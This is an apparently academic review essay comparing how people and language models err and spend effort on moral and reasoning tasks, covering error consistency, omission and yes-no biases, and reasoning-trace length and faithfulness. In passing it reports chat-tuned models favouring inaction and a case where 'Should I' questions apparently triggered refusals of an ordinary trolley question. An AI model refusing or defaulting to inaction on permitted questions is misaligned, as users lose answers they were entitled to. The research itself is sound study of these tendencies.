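Two systems that are both usually right will agree on most items even if they work in unrelated ways. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore proposed a measure called error consistency, which corrects for this. They used it to compare people with image-recognition networks. Observed agreement is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what chance would produce given their accuracies, *p* and *q*:

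expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to these two quantities:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the items. If the actual figure is 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. They then share 15 of their 20 errors, compared with the 4 expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than chance predicts, and a kappa of 1 means that they fail on the same items.

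In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a kappa of 0.068 with people and 0.711 with a network modeled on the primate brain. The gap between people and machines has since narrowed on some tasks. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer vision models on distorted images. On one task in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59, above the average of 0.489 for pairs of people.

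Two people can share a strategy without making consistent errors if their errors are slips. If they multiply by the same method and occasionally lose concentration, they will make mistakes on different problems, and their kappa could be near zero. Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and "necessary" is too strong in such cases.

Kappa is also hard to interpret when accuracies differ. If people get 80% of items right and a model gets 95%, they can agree on at most 85%, even if the model fails only where people fail. The agreement expected by chance is 77%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.35. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that if either system is perfect, kappa is zero whatever the other does. It also shows that when the accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.69 is what would result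 if one system copied 69% of the other's responses and gave the rest independently. Even with 400 items, the paper finds, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, so a typical set of a dozen or so moral dilemmas is far too small.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday reasoning problems. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The answer is "colder", but both people and models often got it wrong. People averaged 71% correct. Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched them best, averaged 61%, and its results across types of problem correlated .89 with theirs. A second group of people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problems again, so the human errors were not just slips. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were much more accurate than people, at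 90% and 87%, but their results matched people's less closely.

Stronger models make fewer errors, which can make their error rates less like people's, but the errors they still make may be more like human ones. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on logic problems for which a psychological theory predicts particular human fallacies. The predicted fallacies tended to make up a larger share of the wrong answers in stronger models, although the correlation was moderate (about .4).

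### What counts as an error when people disagree

Most moral vignettes have no agreed correct answer. Researchers can instead state a benchmark, such as always choosing the option that saves the most lives, and compare how people and models depart from it without claiming that the benchmark is morally correct. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, warn that a departure from a norm may be a sensible adaptation to context rather than an error. This possibility matters more for deciding whether to correct a model than for comparing it with people.

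A benchmark adds little when the questions are yes-or-no. Two respondents who both depart from it have given the same answer, so a shared departure is just a matching verdict. Their observed agreement is therefore the same under any benchmark, and only the correction for chance changes.

The other substitute is inconsistency. If someone approves of an act under one wording and disapproves of it under another with the same meaning, at least one of the verdicts is wrong by that person's own standards, and researchers don't have to decide which one.

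Different answers to two wordings are inconsistent only if the wordings mean the same thing, and a refusal shouldn't count as a verdict. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem. When he mentioned the problem by name and asked "Should I pull the lever?", 14% of responses were yes and 69% gave no clear answer. When he asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, 99% were yes. An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so those answers need not conflict. Himmelreich thinks that "Should I" triggered safety refusals. But when he kept that question and described the case in full, every response was yes, so the phrase alone can't explain the refusals.

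### Omission bias and the habit of saying "no"

The best-known study of such inconsistencies is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). It found that models share people's omission bias but also have a yes-no bias that people don't. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, even when acting would turn out as well or better, and is close to what the CNI model's *I* measures. A yes-no bias is a preference for the word "yes" or the word "no", whatever the answer commits the speaker to.

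An example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* helps separate errors from inconsistencies. Your roommate needs help, and you are either already on an important call or sitting with the roommate just before the call starts.

| Situation | Question | Pure omission bias | Pure "no" bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call | Do you leave it to help? | No | No |
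| On the call | Do you stay on it? | Yes | No |
| With the roommate | Do you leave for the call? | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No |

Someone with a pure omission bias does nothing in both situations, which helps in one but not the other, while someone with a pure "no" bias contradicts themselves within each situation.

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 people from a representative US sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the two kinds of cases they used. Thirteen of the 22 cases were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were more altruistic than people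 in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger omission bias, favoring inaction whether or not acting would break a rule.

The second study reworded the dilemmas and found both the omission bias and a bias toward "no" in most of the models. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o did not show the "no" bias. It gives the sample as 490 people, while a later abstract under the same title (2024) gives 474. The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, and the models showed both biases again. According to 404 Media, rewording the question shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7.

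In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot had strong omission and yes-no biases. The version trained only to predict text did not, and neither did Centaur, the version fine-tuned on human choices. They conclude that fine-tuning for chat probably produces both biases. This is good evidence, but it covers only one family of models. The version trained only to predict text would also show no bias if it answered almost at random, so Centaur's result is more convincing.

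### What the two biases imply about process

The yes-no bias is evidence against a process match. If a model's decision depends on whether the question mentions leaving or staying, some part of how it gets from the story to an answer has little or no counterpart in people. That part could be just the last step, in which the model turns a judgment into "yes" or "no", and the earlier steps could still match those in people.

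The omission bias is weaker evidence for a process match than it seems. The models' bias is larger than people's, like many of the effects in replications, and it also appears where people's does not. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the Reddit dilemmas. If the same process produced the bias in people and models, it should fade in the models under the conditions where it fades in people.

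The evidence about fine-tuning also suggests that omission bias may come from different processes in people and models, since people don't acquire theirs from training as chatbots. This isn't conclusive, because two systems can learn the same process by different routes. But the models' bias could plausibly come from developers teaching them to be cautious about telling users to do things, as "don't act" is often the cautious advice.

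Researchers can also mistake one bias for the other. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 pairs of questions about contested cases. In one pair, a friend can put an injured deer out of its misery. The model is asked in one question whether to have the friend do it, and in the other whether to stop him when he is about to. Lee and colleagues count "no" to both as omission bias, and find rates from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. But these questions correspond to the first and third rows of the table, where both biases lead to the same answers, so a model that said "no" to everything would score 100%. Adding questions in which "yes" means doing nothing, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", would separate the two biases.

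### Where the "no" comes from

A "no" can have several causes. In a yes-or-no question, the word, its position among the options and the verdict it expresses all change together. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied them separately in 1.35 million trials on ten recent models, using 20 moral dilemmas, many from Cheung and colleagues' work. Huang switched the question between "approve" and "oppose", reversed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B".

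Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without a reasoning trace, had the largest overall bias toward "no", −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. With neutral labels, it had almost no preference for affirming or denying what the question proposed. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna had an overall bias of only −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a clear preference (0.42) for affirming, whether the question asked if it approved or if it opposed.

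These two patterns have different implications for a process match. Sonnet's bias looks like a fault in the answering step, which researchers can work around. When Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the statements, the results correlated well with the models' ratings of the same options (median .87). Luna's preference is harder to dismiss as a habit about words. It also superficially resembles people's tendency to agree with whatever a survey question suggests. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five older models for this tendency, using questions about legal texts. In English, the models instead leaned toward "no" in most cases, even when "no" meant agreeing. Huang did not test people, so it is unknown whether Luna's preference matches theirs in size or appears in the same dilemmas.

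### Whether biased text taught the biased answers

Even when people and models share an error, the model may have learned it from text, as it may have learned Knobe's asymmetry from word associations. Dentella and colleagues argue that cognitive biases are present throughout the statistics of language, so a model that predicts words well will reproduce them. If they are right, a shared error is evidence about the training text, not about shared reasoning.

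Llama 3.1 showed no omission bias before fine-tuning, which is evidence against its having learned the bias from ordinary text. People may have taught it the bias in another way, though. Maier, a co-author of the study, told Dolan that developers commonly align models using people's judgments of their responses. Raters who prefer cautious answers could teach a model to favor inaction.

Another test is whether simple word statistics explain the errors. Studdiford and Lupyan controlled for how common the three-word sequences in each problem were, and for how improbable the problem's text was according to GPT-2, an early language model. The models' answers still predicted people's accuracy almost as well as before. This rules out the crudest version of the text explanation, but a much larger model could still learn subtler patterns that GPT-2 was too small to learn.

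A third approach is to use tasks for which the training text contains few human mistakes to copy. ARC puzzles suit this approach because people seldom write out wrong solutions to puzzles about colored grids. It is therefore harder to explain the similar kinds of error that LeGris and colleagues found there as imitation. Researchers could study moral judgment in a similar way by inventing a game with unfamiliar rules and asking who deserves blame for breaking them.

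The source of an error is easier to narrow down when only models make it. A model can't learn a bias directly from people's writing if people don't have that bias, so a strong yes-no bias must come from somewhere else, such as how the model was trained or how it produces an answer.

### An error that comes from predicting text

Some errors point to a model's own way of working. GPT-4, for example, has trouble counting to 29, which is less common in text than 30. Ku and colleagues describe the same effect in a task that involved decoding a simple cipher, where GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

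Bayes' rule shows how training to predict text could cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's internal representation of a list fits 29 and 30 letters equally well, and that "30" is nine times as common in text as "29". A good predictor of text would then answer "30" with probability 0.9, so it would be right 90% of the time when the list had 30 letters and 10% when it had 29.

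People also rely on what is likely when the evidence is unclear, for example when they read bad handwriting. But someone who counts letters one at a time has no reason to do better with 30 letters than with 29. The difference in GPT-4's accuracy is therefore evidence that it was not counting this way, which its correct answers alone would not have shown.

A moral version could ask how much a careless neighbor should pay for something he broke, with a replacement cost of $30 in one story and $29 in the other. If a model recommended the exact cost more often in the $30 story, the frequency of the number might be influencing its answer. Researchers would need to give people the same stories, because people like round numbers too. If both people and the model rounded $29 up to $30, the shared error would have two possible causes. A less familiar currency in which 29 was the usual price might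 help to distinguish them.

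## Comparing response times with model effort

Errors can reveal the process behind answers, and timing can do so even when every answer is right. For instance, adding the numbers from 1 to *n* with a running total takes much longer as *n* grows, but using the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 doesn't. On most of the tasks that researchers have tried, the cases that take people longest also take a language model the most work. But two quite different processes can take longer on the same cases, and in moral psychology it isn't even clear what slow judgments show about people.

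### What slow moral judgments show about people

The best-known argument from response times in moral psychology supports the dual-process model of Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, explains that the model distinguishes quick, effortless, unconscious Type 1 processing from slower, effortful, conscious Type 2 processing. Type 1 processing typically leads to judgments that fit rights and duties, such as disapproving of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, and Type 2 processing to judgments that fit cost-benefit reasoning, such as approving of the push.

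If Greene's theory is right, people who approve of the push should take longer than people who refuse, because they first have to override a quick reaction against it. Greene and his colleagues reported slower approvals in cases like this one and took this as evidence for the theory.

But slow answers may only be a sign of a close choice. Suppose people keep weighing reasons for and against until one side leads by a fixed margin. A standard formula for this kind of process, from what psychologists call the drift-diffusion model, is

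average decision time = (*a*/*v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

where *a* is the margin, *v* is how strongly the reasons favor one side, and *s* is how much random noise affects the weighing. The time is longest, *a*²/*s*², when the two sides are evenly balanced. There is only one process here, and in this simple version, approving of an act takes as long on average as refusing it.

Approvals can still look slower. In this invented example, 100 people judge each of two dilemmas, and the longest average time is 10 seconds.

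| Dilemma | Approve | Refuse | Average time for either answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People split evenly | 50 | 50 | 10 seconds |
| Nearly everyone refuses | 2 | 98 | 4.9 seconds |

If a researcher pools the two dilemmas, approvals take an average of 9.8 seconds and refusals 6.6, because nearly all the approvals come from the harder dilemma. To tell the two explanations apart, the researcher could add cases in which most people approve of breaking a rule. For these cases, Greene's model still predicts slow approvals, while the close-choice explanation predicts that refusals will look slower.

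Another way to test the dual-process model is to encourage or hinder Type 2 processing and see whether people's judgments change. Researchers have asked participants to memorize a pattern of dots while making judgments, deprived them of sleep, told them to think carefully, or limited their time. Rehren combined 68 such studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. The overall effect was in the direction the model predicts but not statistically significant. It was also not significant for dilemmas like the footbridge case, which many researchers consider the best test of the model, or in the 12 studies whose design allowed separate estimates of people's concern for rules and for consequences.

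A non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect, and many of these studies didn't check whether the dots or the deadline had changed how people thought. But if deliberation strongly favored cost-benefit judgments, a sample of 14,003 people would probably have shown it. So a researcher who found that a model used more effort before approving of the push would not know which human process this matched, or whether people have the two processes at all.

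### What could stand in for time in a model

A model's response time is easy to measure but is a poor guide to its effort. Response time depends on the hardware, so MIT researchers did not use it to compare models with people, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. It also depends heavily on the kind of model. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* used exam questions about oral surgery and found median times from 0.1 seconds for a fast Gemini model to 3.1 seconds for a slower one. GPT-4o took 0.2 seconds whether its answer was right or wrong. A standard model passes every token through the same number of layers, so a one-word answer takes about as much computation for a difficult dilemma as for an easy question of the same length.

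Researchers therefore use other measures, each with its own linking assumption.

| Measure | Linking assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens in the reasoning trace | Longer traces correspond to longer human response times | A model may go on writing after its answer is fixed |
| Probability gap between the two likeliest answers | Smaller gaps correspond to longer times | The gap shows how the choice ended, not how it unfolded |
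| Change across layers | Answers that emerge in later layers correspond to longer times | Researchers need the hidden states, and readings from middle layers can mislead |

The probability gap is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to two answers. With natural logarithms, the gap is about 2.2 when the model gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and 0.2 when the split is 55% to 45%. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, reports that Lampinen and colleagues found larger gaps on logic problems that people answered faster.

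In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) studied changes across layers in 20 open models, using six domains that ranged from naming capital cities to recognizing objects in distorted pictures. They used a technique called the logit lens, which takes the step that normally turns the final hidden state into probabilities and applies it after every layer. This shows which answer the model would favor if it stopped at that layer.

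An example shows how two of their measures work. Suppose a four-layer model has to name the capital of Illinois. The right answer is "Springfield" and the tempting wrong answer is "Chicago". After each layer, we subtract the log probability of "Chicago" from that of "Springfield" and get 0.1, −1.5, −0.4 and 2.0. The "time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, here the fourth. The "change of mind" is how far the difference rises from its lowest value, counting only the part of the rise below zero, here 1.5 (from −1.5 to 0).

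Both measures were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. On the questions about capitals, a mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, favored the large city in its middle layers and the capital in later ones. The small GPT-2 favored the large city throughout, while the very large Llama 3.1 405B always favored the capital. Adding measures of change across layers to the models' final probabilities also improved predictions of human data, such as accuracy and response times.

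The pattern in OLMo-2 looks like a quick intuition followed by a correction, which resembles Greene's model. However, the change-of-mind measure did not show the expected difference in syllogisms or in questions about gender and occupation, the two domains that require some reasoning. The effect was also strongest in mid-sized models, so finding it in one model does not mean a larger one will have it. Researchers could easily run a moral version on an open model by checking whether the middle layers favor "no" to the footbridge push even when the final answer is "yes".

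### Problems that take longer for both

Most of the recent debate is about the first measure, the length of the reasoning trace. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, gave people and DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of reasoning problem, from arithmetic to the colored-grid puzzles of ARC. The model wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average correlation within a task as .57 and the correlation across tasks as .97.

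The .97 correlation across tasks is less informative than it looks because it comes from only seven averages. Arithmetic was the quickest task for both people and the model, and the grid puzzles were the slowest. Almost any system that needs more steps for bigger problems would put those two in the same order. The correlations within tasks, which ranged from .34 to .89, are better evidence because they compare problems of the same kind.

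Three critical letters followed in the same journal, *PNAS*, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each.

In the first letter, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argue that the correlation may have nothing to do with the work of solving the problem. They made the model gpt-oss-120b write longer traces, shorter traces or none at all on six of the tasks, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of them. The model also wrote about as many tokens when adding one-digit numbers as two-digit numbers, although people were slower with two digits. They suspect that models learn from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions and simply reproduce the pattern.

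De Varda and colleagues reply that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length varies with several dimensions of a problem's complexity. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues see a floor effect in very easy sums, which are too trivial for differences in trace length to show.

The accuracy test is only partly relevant, because a task can be hard or easy whether or not extra effort helps. Spending a full minute on 7 + 5 won't improve the answer, but 7 + 5 is still easier than 68 + 57. The runs without a trace are a more serious problem for the comparison, because if the model does as well without writing a trace, much of the trace can't be the work that produces the answer.

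Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to detect when a model's answer was settled, and found that models often continue to write after that point. Stopping them early cut token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models' traces had minimal effect on their answers to math questions. A token count therefore includes a good deal of writing that does little or nothing to decide the answer. Human response times also include more than deciding, such as reading the question and pressing a key, but there is no reason to expect the two mixtures to be alike.

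The suggestion that models copy the length of worked solutions is easier to test. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study that compared "teacher" models, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, with "student" models trained to imitate the reasoning traces of such models. The average correlation between model effort and human response times was .64 for the teachers and .34 for the students. If copying were the main source of the correlation, it should have been about as high for the students as for the teachers. Copying may still explain some of it, since .34 is well above zero.

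In the second letter, Yueqing Hu (who did not co-write the layer study) argues that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next tokens without representing the underlying computation. De Varda and colleagues answer that a trace's length can follow difficulty even if the trace isn't faithful. That is a good answer if the claim is only about length, but it also means that the correlation can't show that a trace's content is faithful.

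The third letter, by Marin Dujmović, compares a bird to a car to argue that two systems can behave similarly without sharing a mechanism. Both take longer over longer journeys, so their travel times will correlate, but we can't infer anything about wings or engines from that. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this and don't claim that the correlation between response times and model effort demonstrates a shared process. They describe it as an empirical regularity that needs explaining, and place it at a "rational" level, where the question is how a system should distribute effort, rather than at the level of algorithms.

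### Changing the effort setting and the task

Some models have a setting for how much effort to put into reasoning. Hu and Wang (Yueqing Hu is also an author of the second letter) tested two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort on six of the original tasks. The correlation with human response times was nearly the same at every setting. They conclude that models learn during training how to distribute effort, and that the setting doesn't change that distribution.

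This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. The setting hardly changed the length of the traces, and made practically no difference for arithmetic. Hu and Wang write in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting did not change trace length. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, of 0.41 to 0.43. These values weakly favor the hypothesis that the setting had no effect, but a value usually has to be below 1/3 to count as even moderate evidence.

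Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier problems with harder ones in four ways: addition with subtraction, no carrying with carrying, two numbers with three, and one digit with two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder problems. Only about 16 of these comparisons were independent, because each was repeated at three effort settings that produced similar traces, but the pattern is still clear. Carrying reliably slowed people when problems used numerals but not when they used words, and the larger model showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more about hard-looking problems would not easily explain this difference.

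Trace length also correlates with human response times on less formal problems. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. Text length alone correlated .67 with people's times, presumably because longer texts take longer to read. After controlling for length, the correlations between human times and seven models' token counts ranged from .23 to .55. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model instructed to think step by step, reached .20, which was not statistically significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's .33. Specialized training in reasoning may therefore add less to the correlation with human times than its defenders suppose.

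The match doesn't appear in every task. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five models two experiments that Gatti and colleagues had run on people. The task was to choose which of two options was closer in meaning to a third item, and the questions used invented words that sound Italian. For the two reasoning models, the number of tokens generated had no consistent relation to how hard people found the choice. People seem to rely on fragments of words that suggest a meaning, and models may not use the same fragments because their software often splits invented words in different places. Human and model effort may correspond only when people and models can use the same information.

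### When people give up and models continue

A correlation across problems also does not show what happens within each problem. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Han-yu Wang (2026) reanalyzed the human and model data released by de Varda and colleagues to compare successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

The grid puzzles that took people longer also tended to produce longer model traces (correlations of .16 to .30). But for any given puzzle, models wrote more when they failed, while people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, probably because some people gave up early. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid and the slowest quarter had a median of 79. Failed model traces contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually" than successful ones of similar length.

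The pattern was similar but weaker for problems about everyday intuition. The models' successful traces were about 28% shorter than their failed ones, while people took slightly longer when they succeeded than when they failed, though that difference could be due to chance. On relational reasoning, in which people infer how things compare from a few statements, the result depended on the analysis. When Wang analyzed people and models separately, both spent longer on their successes. When he analyzed them jointly on the problems they had in common, people and models showed opposite patterns, but this is weak evidence because each model made only five to eight errors.

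Another limitation is that each model attempted each problem once, so successes and failures on the same problem come from different models, not from repeated attempts by one model. The human data don't identify participants, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from some people being more persistent than others. Even so, the grid puzzles show that the same problems can be hard for both people and models while the two respond to difficulty in opposite ways.

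A moral dilemma usually has no agreed answer, so no response counts as a failed attempt. But within the footbridge dilemma, a researcher could compare the response times of people who approve of the push with those of people who refuse, and compare a model's effort across repeated runs in the same way. This would avoid pooling different dilemmas, which can make approvals look slow.

### Similar posts take longer to judge

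Davidson's experiment on content moderation is the closest of these studies to moral judgment. People and models decided which of two social media posts was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. Unlike arithmetic, the task has no correct answers. Davidson also predicted which pairs would be hard, instead of inferring difficulty from how long people took.

The posts came from a set of 210,000 artificial posts that resembled screenshots from X. They varied in the slur they contained, if any, and in swearing, topic, the user's apparent race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. The seven slur conditions ranged from no slur to racist slurs, ordered by offensiveness according to earlier ratings. Each of 1,854 adults in the United States saw 15 random pairs of posts alongside the hate speech policy, and Davidson recorded the time until their first click. The average, excluding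 implausibly fast and slow responses, was 15.3 seconds.

Six reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and three open models, the newest from April 2026) judged the same pairs. Davidson expected both people and models to decide quickly when one post's slur was much more offensive, since they could rely on the slur alone. When the slurs were equally offensive, they would have to consider other features.

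The results fit this prediction.

| Comparison | People's times | Models' trace lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Same slur condition in both posts, against all other pairs | 31% longer | 51% to 306% longer |
| No slur in either post, against one racist slur and no slur | 69% longer | 109% to 1,009% longer |

The models' effort varied far more than people's response times, but these percentages aren't directly comparable because the human times include reading and clicking. Suppose someone spends 10 seconds reading and 4 seconds deciding. If the total rises by 31%, to 18.3 seconds, and reading still takes 10, the time spent deciding has more than doubled. Including reading and clicking could therefore explain an unknown part of the difference between people and models.

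The difference in the shape of the distributions may be more informative. People's response times formed a single hump, while trace lengths for five of the six models did not, with some traces short and others long. This could mean that the models switch between two ways of judging and people don't. But as Davidson points out, one process could also produce two humps if it handled a mix of easy and hard pairs.

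Davidson and two assistants also coded 200 of Gemini's summaries of its own reasoning. The topic came up in 95% of summaries when both posts had the same slur condition and in 78% when the conditions differed. Replies and likes also came up more often when the conditions matched. This fits the idea that secondary features matter more when the slur doesn't settle the choice, as long as the summaries reflect what influenced the decision.

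### Why the correlations rise from .19 to .93

The correlation between human response times and models' token counts was only .15 to .19 for single decisions, but .85 to .93 for averages over the 28 possible combinations of slur conditions. Both results are correct, but the higher correlations describe differences between condition averages rather than between individual decisions.

The time one person takes on one pair of posts depends on many things besides the pair's difficulty, such as whether the person gets distracted or is slow to click. Averaging over many decisions largely cancels out these effects and leaves the difficulty that the pairs have in common.

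A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that the kind of pair accounts for a share *V* of the variation in single human times and that the rest is random noise. Suppose also that a model's token count reflects the difficulty of each kind of pair perfectly. The correlation between token counts and averages of *n* human times is then

√(*V* / (*V* + (1 − *V*)/*n*))

If *V* is only 4%, an invented figure, the correlation for single decisions is √0.04 = .20. With 64 decisions in each average, the correlation rises to √(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.015)) ≈ .85. The table compares this formula with Davidson's results. The third column is his estimate of the highest correlation any predictor could reach, given the noise in the human data.

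| Decisions per average | Formula with *V* = 4% | Highest possible, as estimated | The six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | about .26 | .15 to .19 |
| About 6 | .45 | .43 | .35 to .41 |
| About 64 | .85 | .88 | .74 to .80 |
| About 970 | .99 | .99 | .85 to .93 |

The estimate of .26 in the first row comes from a different method, because only one person judged each pair. This estimate leaves out effects that depend on combinations of features, so the true limit could be higher.

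Averaging alone doesn't create a correlation. When Davidson put pairs into random groups of the same sizes, the correlations stayed at .14 to .19, because random groups all have about the same average difficulty. The correlations rose only when the pairs in a group had features in common.

The low figure means that a model's token count is a poor guide to how long a particular person will take over a particular pair. The high figure means that the same *kinds* of pair are hard for people and models. A high correlation is easier to get here than it sounds, because Davidson designed the 28 combinations to differ in difficulty. A formula that used only the difference in offensiveness between two slurs, and rated the closest pairs hardest, would probably correlate well with the human averages too. Leaving out the pairs with identical slur conditions lowers the models' correlations to between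 .72 and .88, so those pairs don't fully explain the high figure.

### What shared difficulty can support

People and models can find the same cases hard and still disagree about them. On the fifth of pairs where a model wrote the most, it chose the same post as the person 51% to 63% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. On the fifth where it wrote the least, they agreed 75% to 95% of the time. Two people might disagree just as often on the hard pairs, but we can't tell from this study. Davidson suggests using long traces to flag cases for human review, which seems sensible and doesn't require people and models to share a process.

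The study counts against some accounts of what the models do. A model that worked through the same checklist at the same length for every pair would not write more when the slurs were equally offensive. At least two other processes would lead it to write more in that case. In the shortcut Davidson has in mind, the model compares the slurs first and considers other features only if the slurs don't settle the choice. In the second process, the model weighs all the features together until one post leads by a fixed margin, as in the close-choice explanation of Greene's slow approvals.

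These two processes predict different results for pairs in which the slurs differ greatly in severity but the other features favor the opposite choice. Suppose one post contains a racist slur and has no likes or replies, while the other contains a mild insult, a lot of swearing and many approving replies. Someone who looks at the slur first should decide as fast as usual, while someone who weighs everything should be slower because the posts are more evenly matched. Davidson's data should already include such pairs, since the other features varied at random. If both people and a model slowed down on them, or neither did, that would be better evidence that they use the same process than the correlation of .93.

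A test on moral dilemmas could separate the effect of a close choice from the effect of a conflict with a rule in a similar way. In one dilemma, a rescuer can reach only one of two equally large groups, so the choice is close but no rule forbids either option. In another, the rescuer can save the larger group only by killing someone, and people split evenly over whether to do it. People should take equally long over both dilemmas if only the closeness of the choice slows them down, and longer over the second if overriding a rule does. The researcher would have to use stories of the same length, because differences in reading time could hide the effect, and test people first to establish which pattern the model has to match.

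## Using written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning traces can be longer for harder cases even if nothing in them describes how the model reached its answer. To use a trace's content as evidence of a process match, a researcher needs to know how faithful it is, meaning how far it reflects what produced the answer. A trace might say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally because he knew the harm would happen and didn't care. That looks like a record of the model's steps, but people also tend to write this when they explain such an answer.

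Three questions about a trace need separate tests.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Does the trace name the factors that people name? | Code the reasons in traces and in people's explanations, then compare them |
| Did those factors move the answer? | Change each factor in the story, then compare its effect with the weight the trace gives it |
| Did the text take part in producing the answer? | Edit, cut short or replace the trace, then see whether the answer changes |

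### A trace that cites intention

Suppose Dana breaks her neighbor's bicycle, either on purpose or by accident, and the bicycle is worth either $2,000 or $50. In 100 runs of each of the four versions, a model writes a reasoning trace and then a verdict on whether Dana deserves serious blame. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Traces that discuss intention | Model says yes | People say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
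| On purpose, $2,000 | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| By accident, $2,000 | 94% | 86% | 35% |
| On purpose, $50 | 95% | 31% | 70% |
| By accident, $50 | 93% | 29% | 15% |

The model discusses intention in nearly all its traces, as most people would if asked to explain their answers. When Dana acts on purpose, it typically writes that she meant to do it and so deserves serious blame. When it was an accident, it writes that she should have been more careful. But averaged over the two prices, acting on purpose adds only 2 percentage points to the model's "yes" rate, compared with 55 to people's. The price, which few traces mention, adds 57 points for the model and 20 for people.

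Intention makes almost no difference even in the last two rows, where the model's answer is yes less than a third of the time. If a $2,000 loss is enough for serious blame on its own, that could explain why intention adds so little in the first two rows, but not in the last two.

The text may still have affected the answer. Suppose the researcher takes a trace that ended in "yes" for the $50 accident and pastes it into new runs of the same story, and the "yes" rate rises from 29% to 85%. One explanation is that the price influenced the trace's conclusion, that conclusion influenced the answer, and the remarks about intention had no effect.

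### What people can report about their own judgments

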